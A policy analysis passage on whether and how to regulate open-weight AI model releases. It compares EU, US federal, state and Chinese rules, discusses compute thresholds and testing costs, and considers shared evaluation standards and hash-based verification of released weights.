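Critics accuse Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed models from cheaper competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei denies this. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* similarly notes that the mandatory reviews OpenAI proposed would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut Chinese open models out of the American market.

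Testing costs are a greater burden for developers of cheaper models. If a proper set of tests costs $5 million, it adds 5% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train and doubles the cost of one that took $5 million. An exemption for less capable models would address most of this problem, and a government laboratory could do some of the testing at public expense. Some of the companies that publish the most capable weights, such as Alibaba and Tencent, are also among the largest technology companies in the world.

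The charge is stronger when applied to the threshold itself. If an open-weight model must stop at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, companies that sell hosted models keep the most capable part of the market to themselves, even if their motives are honest. The lower threshold is justified only if the same ability does more harm without filters and monitoring, and regulators should ask for evidence of that at each threshold. The signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. Motives on either side are a reason to have someone independent set the threshold, but they are not evidence of where it should be.

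David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, makes a different objection. Fortune (2026) reports his warning that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, with developers waiting for approval of their models while China adopted no such constraint. Fortune replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Deadlines for the regulator would shorten the wait, but create a problem for open weights if a missed deadline counts as approval.

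*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a bargain that would partly address the worry about competition. AI companies would receive protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would give developers an alternative to Chinese models, but it could also create pressure to pass a model because its release date had arrived.

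### Who can require a test or stop a release

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published the federal government's main study of open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. That was reasonable for the models of the time, but the government still has no public rule for when to act on the evidence.

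The following table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Tests | Disclosure | Halt | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Required | To the regulator | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Covered |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Required of signatories | To the regulator, with some summaries made public | Signatories must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Covered |
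| US executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Government access for up to 30 days | No duty to publish results | None | Left out in August, then under reconsideration |
| California's frontier AI law | No particular test required | Safety framework, release reports and serious incidents | None | Covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No particular test required | Similar to California | None | Covered |
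| China's rules for generative AI services | Security assessment for many public services | Filing with the regulator | Regulators can stop a service | Not covered by publication alone |

The European Union's law is the strictest of these. It exempts many open-source models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Developers of those models must test them (including adversarially), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. The law also applies to foreign developers that offer a model in Europe. The voluntary code adds detail, including a safety margin in the criteria for acceptable risk, and generally calls for outside evaluators to take part.

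The law presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. A common estimate of this number is six times the parameters in use for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

about a third of the limit. The Commission can designate a model below the limit, but an efficient developer could publish a very capable one before anyone did so. The Commission's power to withdraw a model also does nothing about copies that people have already downloaded.

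California's law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, so it could miss even more of the efficient open models. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have banned releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law follows California's approach, and neither state requires developers to get approval before a release.

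The federal position is less clear. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the June order lets companies give the government early access to their most powerful models and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. The National Security Agency sets a classified benchmark for which models qualify. In August the White House told companies that the framework covered only closed models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a report that officials might include open models once they reached the frontier.

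Tech Brew suggests that one reason for the exclusion is that a review means little if anyone can remove a model's safeguards afterwards. This is a good argument against reviewing an open model's refusals, but not against testing what the model can do without its safeguards.

The government can also act without a licensing law. In June it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after judging them unsafe for release, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. With an open-weight model, the government would have to issue such an order before publication.

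Congress is considering firmer powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would make developers submit powerful models to the NSA for 30 days before release, which could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that a developer could go ahead if the government failed to finish in time. This is a sensible protection against delay for hosted models, but with open weights, an understaffed agency that missed the deadline could allow a release that can't be reversed.

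Webster points out that China can already stop a release, by legal or other means, and concludes that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for more open source, but also for security and better protection against loss of control. Webster reads this as a tension that the government has not resolved. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because China already monitors its internet closely. He thinks a cyber disaster or a demonstration of a biological weapon is more likely to lead to one.

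Since he wrote, the government has moved towards control. Ding and Anderson report that in October the Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Models judged "world-leading" could also face limits on their use abroad. Because anyone in the world can download an openly released model, such a rule could end the open release of China's best models. The reason would be partly strategic, since one analyst told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly views these abilities as assets to protect.

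### What shared thresholds would need

If the main developers all stopped at the same level of danger, the objection that others will release anyway would be much weaker. They would first need common tests, because a shared limit means little if each company measures it differently. An agreement would have to specify the tasks, the fine-tuning, the tools and the number of attempts. The method and the limit could be public, while the exact questions stayed secret so that models could not learn them in training.

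The American arrangements fall short of this. The White House keeps its benchmark classified and has published neither the criteria nor the names of the evaluators, so foreign developers cannot adopt it as a standard. In September, several leading American companies signed a voluntary accord that commits them to outside audits, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or test method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

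Outside verification would be easier for open weights in one respect. An auditor could test the model before release and record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the weights file, which would change if anyone altered the file. Anyone who downloaded the weights could then check that they had the version the auditor tested. Other laboratories could repeat the tests, which they cannot do with a closed model unless its developer lets them. A company that cheated would run a high risk of being caught, but only after its weights were public. Preventing a dangerous release would require an auditor with access beforehand and someone with the authority to act on a bad result.

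Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would be in danger too. Biology is probably the best place to start, since neither the United States nor China gains much from a pathogen that could spread to its own people. Agreeing on hacking tests is harder, because the two governments hack each other and neither will want to reveal what it knows.

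Members would also have to decide what happens when a member breaks the agreement. If one careless release freed everyone to publish, the agreement would be fragile. If each of ten members had a 5% chance of breaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A narrow exception like Larch's, for models that add nothing to what is already public, would be safer.

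No threshold can affect weights that people have already downloaded. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned out after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its hosts eventually removed it, but Transformer reports that it still circulates widely. A website can block exact copies by their hashes, but even slight fine-tuning changes the hash. Other measures reduce the harm without requiring anyone to find the copies. Developers and governments can retest old models as tools improve, and warn defenders when one becomes more dangerous than its developer expected. Cloud companies can refuse to run such a model for customers, and DNA sellers can tighten their checks.
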